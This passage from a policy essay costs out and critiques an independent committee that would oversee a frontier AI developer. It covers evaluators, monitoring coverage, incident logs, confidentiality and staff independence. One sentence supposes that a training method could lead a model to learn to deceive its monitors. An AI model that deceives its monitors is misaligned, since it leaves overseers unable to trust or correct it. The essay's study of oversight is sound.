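| Members | 5 people at $200,000, for two days a week | $1 million |
| Contracted evaluations | 3 at $1.5 million | $4.5 million |
| Incident inquiries | 2 at $500,000, without computing | $1 million |
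| Computing | 10 times what the six-day Hugging Face investigation used | $4 million |
| Secure rooms, devices and security tests | A rough allowance | $1.5 million |
| **Total** | | **$24 million** |

This committee would have cost about 0.19 per cent of Anthropic's 2025 operating expenses, which Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* puts at $12.65 billion. The company has grown quickly since, and Hindustan Times reports that it spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or about $49 million a day. The committee's annual budget would cover just under 12 hours of that spending.

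The figure for technical salaries is the least certain. If good engineers cost $3 million each, the total rises to $44 million, which is still less than one day of Anthropic's computing. The budget looks generous next to that of the UK AI Security Institute, which has £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff, according to Brundage and colleagues. That is less than £660,000 per technical employee, including all other costs, while the committee would spend $2.4 million for each of its ten. Part of the difference is due to lower government salaries and a large institute's ability to share equipment among more people.

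Members' pay matters more than its share of the total suggests. Axon, which makes police equipment, paid the members of its AI ethics board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended, which came to $15,000 a year for two official meetings. A busy expert might give a few days a year for that sum, but not the 15 to 20 hours a week that Schuett and colleagues describe as part-time work. At $200,000 a committee can ask for that much time, though the payment should come through the public body so that members don't owe it to management.

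For a company with revenue of $500 million, by contrast, $24 million would be nearly 5 per cent. A smaller developer needs a smaller committee or shared staff.

### Theft, trade secrets and privilege

Companies can fairly object that every additional person with access is another target for spies. Supervised tests on the company's own machines remove most of the risk to the weights, but evaluators still know valuable information. METR (2026) says it gives each unreleased model an animal codename, lets only the researchers on that evaluation see the model's outputs, and logs slips and near misses. Even so, METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information.

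A committee would be a similar target, probably with less experience. It should leave confidential records on the company's systems wherever it can and take away only its own notes and conclusions. But the company could in principle read what the committee's staff write on those systems, so the staff would need a separate encrypted area for their own work.

Companies have good reason to keep trade secrets from the public, but only a weak case for keeping them from a committee bound by confidentiality. Sources told Reuters that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also bear on a model's risks. For example, a training method might give the company a commercial advantage and also be the reason its model learned to deceive its monitors. The committee needs to see that method, and the company can ask for it to be left out of anything published.

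Legal privilege, which protects confidential communication between a client and a lawyer, is more difficult. If a company shows a lawyer's memo to outsiders, it may lose the right to keep that memo from people who sue it, so its lawyers would advise against showing it even to a friendly committee. The statute could provide that disclosure to the committee doesn't waive privilege, though a state law might not bind a federal court on this. The statute could also avoid most of the problem by giving the committee the facts without the legal advice, since a record such as a log of what an agent did doesn't become privileged when someone emails it to a lawyer.

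### Candour and delay

Engineers may reveal less in their reports if they know a committee will read them. An incident report that now reads "we got lucky, nobody was watching the monitor" could become "monitoring coverage was suboptimal". This seems to me the most serious objection to direct access, because the committee couldn't see what had been left out. There is little evidence on how large the effect would be at an AI company.

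Automatic logs would help because they record what a model did, even if its engineers are guarded in how they describe it. The statute could also protect employees who promptly report their own mistakes, and bar the committee from naming individual staff in its reports.

The objection about delay is easier to quantify. Twenty business days is about 28 calendar days, a quarter of the 110 days between major releases. A committee that started only after the company had finished its own tests might add a month to every launch. If the committee tested a nearly final version while the company ran its own tests, the delay could be as short as the three days for the final check. The company would lose some engineers' time in either case, and Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to handle the evaluators' questions.

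The committee could also do much of its work between launches. Gomez and colleagues compare audits of models, of governance, and of the systems around models, such as monitoring and access controls. They expect model audits to cause the most friction, because these directly delay releases and go out of date fastest. Between launches, the committee can check whether the monitors cover every test, and the results can remain useful for months.

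### Duplicated work and scarce experts

AI companies already have safety teams, and some also hire outside evaluators. Schuett and colleagues asked why a company open to an outside audit would have its ethics board commission one rather than do so itself. The board would then only double-check someone else's work, at considerable cost. They still concluded that an additional safety net was worth the inefficiency when the stakes are high.

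A second check can find faults that a capable internal team has missed or accepted. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the section of an Anthropic risk report on AI systems automating research, and judged that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size and the way it framed its questions, among other problems. A committee member without technical staff could easily miss such ordinary faults of method in a long report.

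A committee can avoid duplicating some work by using the company's internal auditors, if there are any. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argued for such a team, which would examine how well the company managed its risks and report to the board. Internal auditors are supposed to have unrestricted access to the company's information, so the committee wouldn't need to negotiate for access. But Schuett warned that senior management can capture them. To guard against this, the committee should have to approve the appointment, pay and dismissal of the chief auditor.

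Finding enough people may be harder than finding the money. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the specialist organisations and government institutes that assess frontier AI had only a few hundred full-time staff in total. If the six companies that signed the White House accord each had a committee with ten technical staff, the committees would need 60 people, a fifth of a workforce of 300. Every person they hired from METR or Apollo would also weaken an outside evaluator.

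But not all ten need to be experts on frontier models. Gomez and colleagues expect ordinary skills in computer security and auditing to transfer well to checking a company's systems. Someone who has spent years investigating bank fraud could read incident records well after a few months of training. If four of the ten need rare expertise, the six committees would need 24 such people in total, and a statute could phase in the requirement over two or three years.

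### Keeping the committee's staff independent

The committee's analysts would work in the company's building alongside its engineers, and might hope to join them at a much higher salary. That would give them a reason to avoid displeasing the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move in either direction between auditors and the companies they audit, and would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company. For a committee, a year's wait on half pay would cost about $500,000 for each senior engineer who left. Two departures a year would add about 4 per cent to the budget.

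Long waiting periods would also exclude some of the best candidates, since many people who understand frontier models have recently worked for a company that makes them. Brundage and colleagues would let former employees do narrow technical work under someone else's direction. For example, a committee could hire an engineer who recently left OpenAI to explain how the logs work, but have someone else decide whether an incident was serious.

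Contractors can have conflicts of interest too. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly pay Accenture, a consulting firm, to work as an embedded evaluator. The two companies already run a joint business group. Accenture may do the work honestly, but a dispute with Anthropic could put that joint business at risk as well as the evaluation fee. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. A statute could make that a condition of any contract the committee signs.

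Even if the committee's analysts were completely independent, part-time members would depend on them to say which of the 240 records mattered, much as they now depend on management. The analysts have less reason to hide bad news, but they can be wrong, tired or too attached to a theory. A random sample of records would let members check the analysts' choices as well as the company's ratings. The outside evaluators should also send their reports directly to the members, so that the head of the committee's staff can't withhold one.
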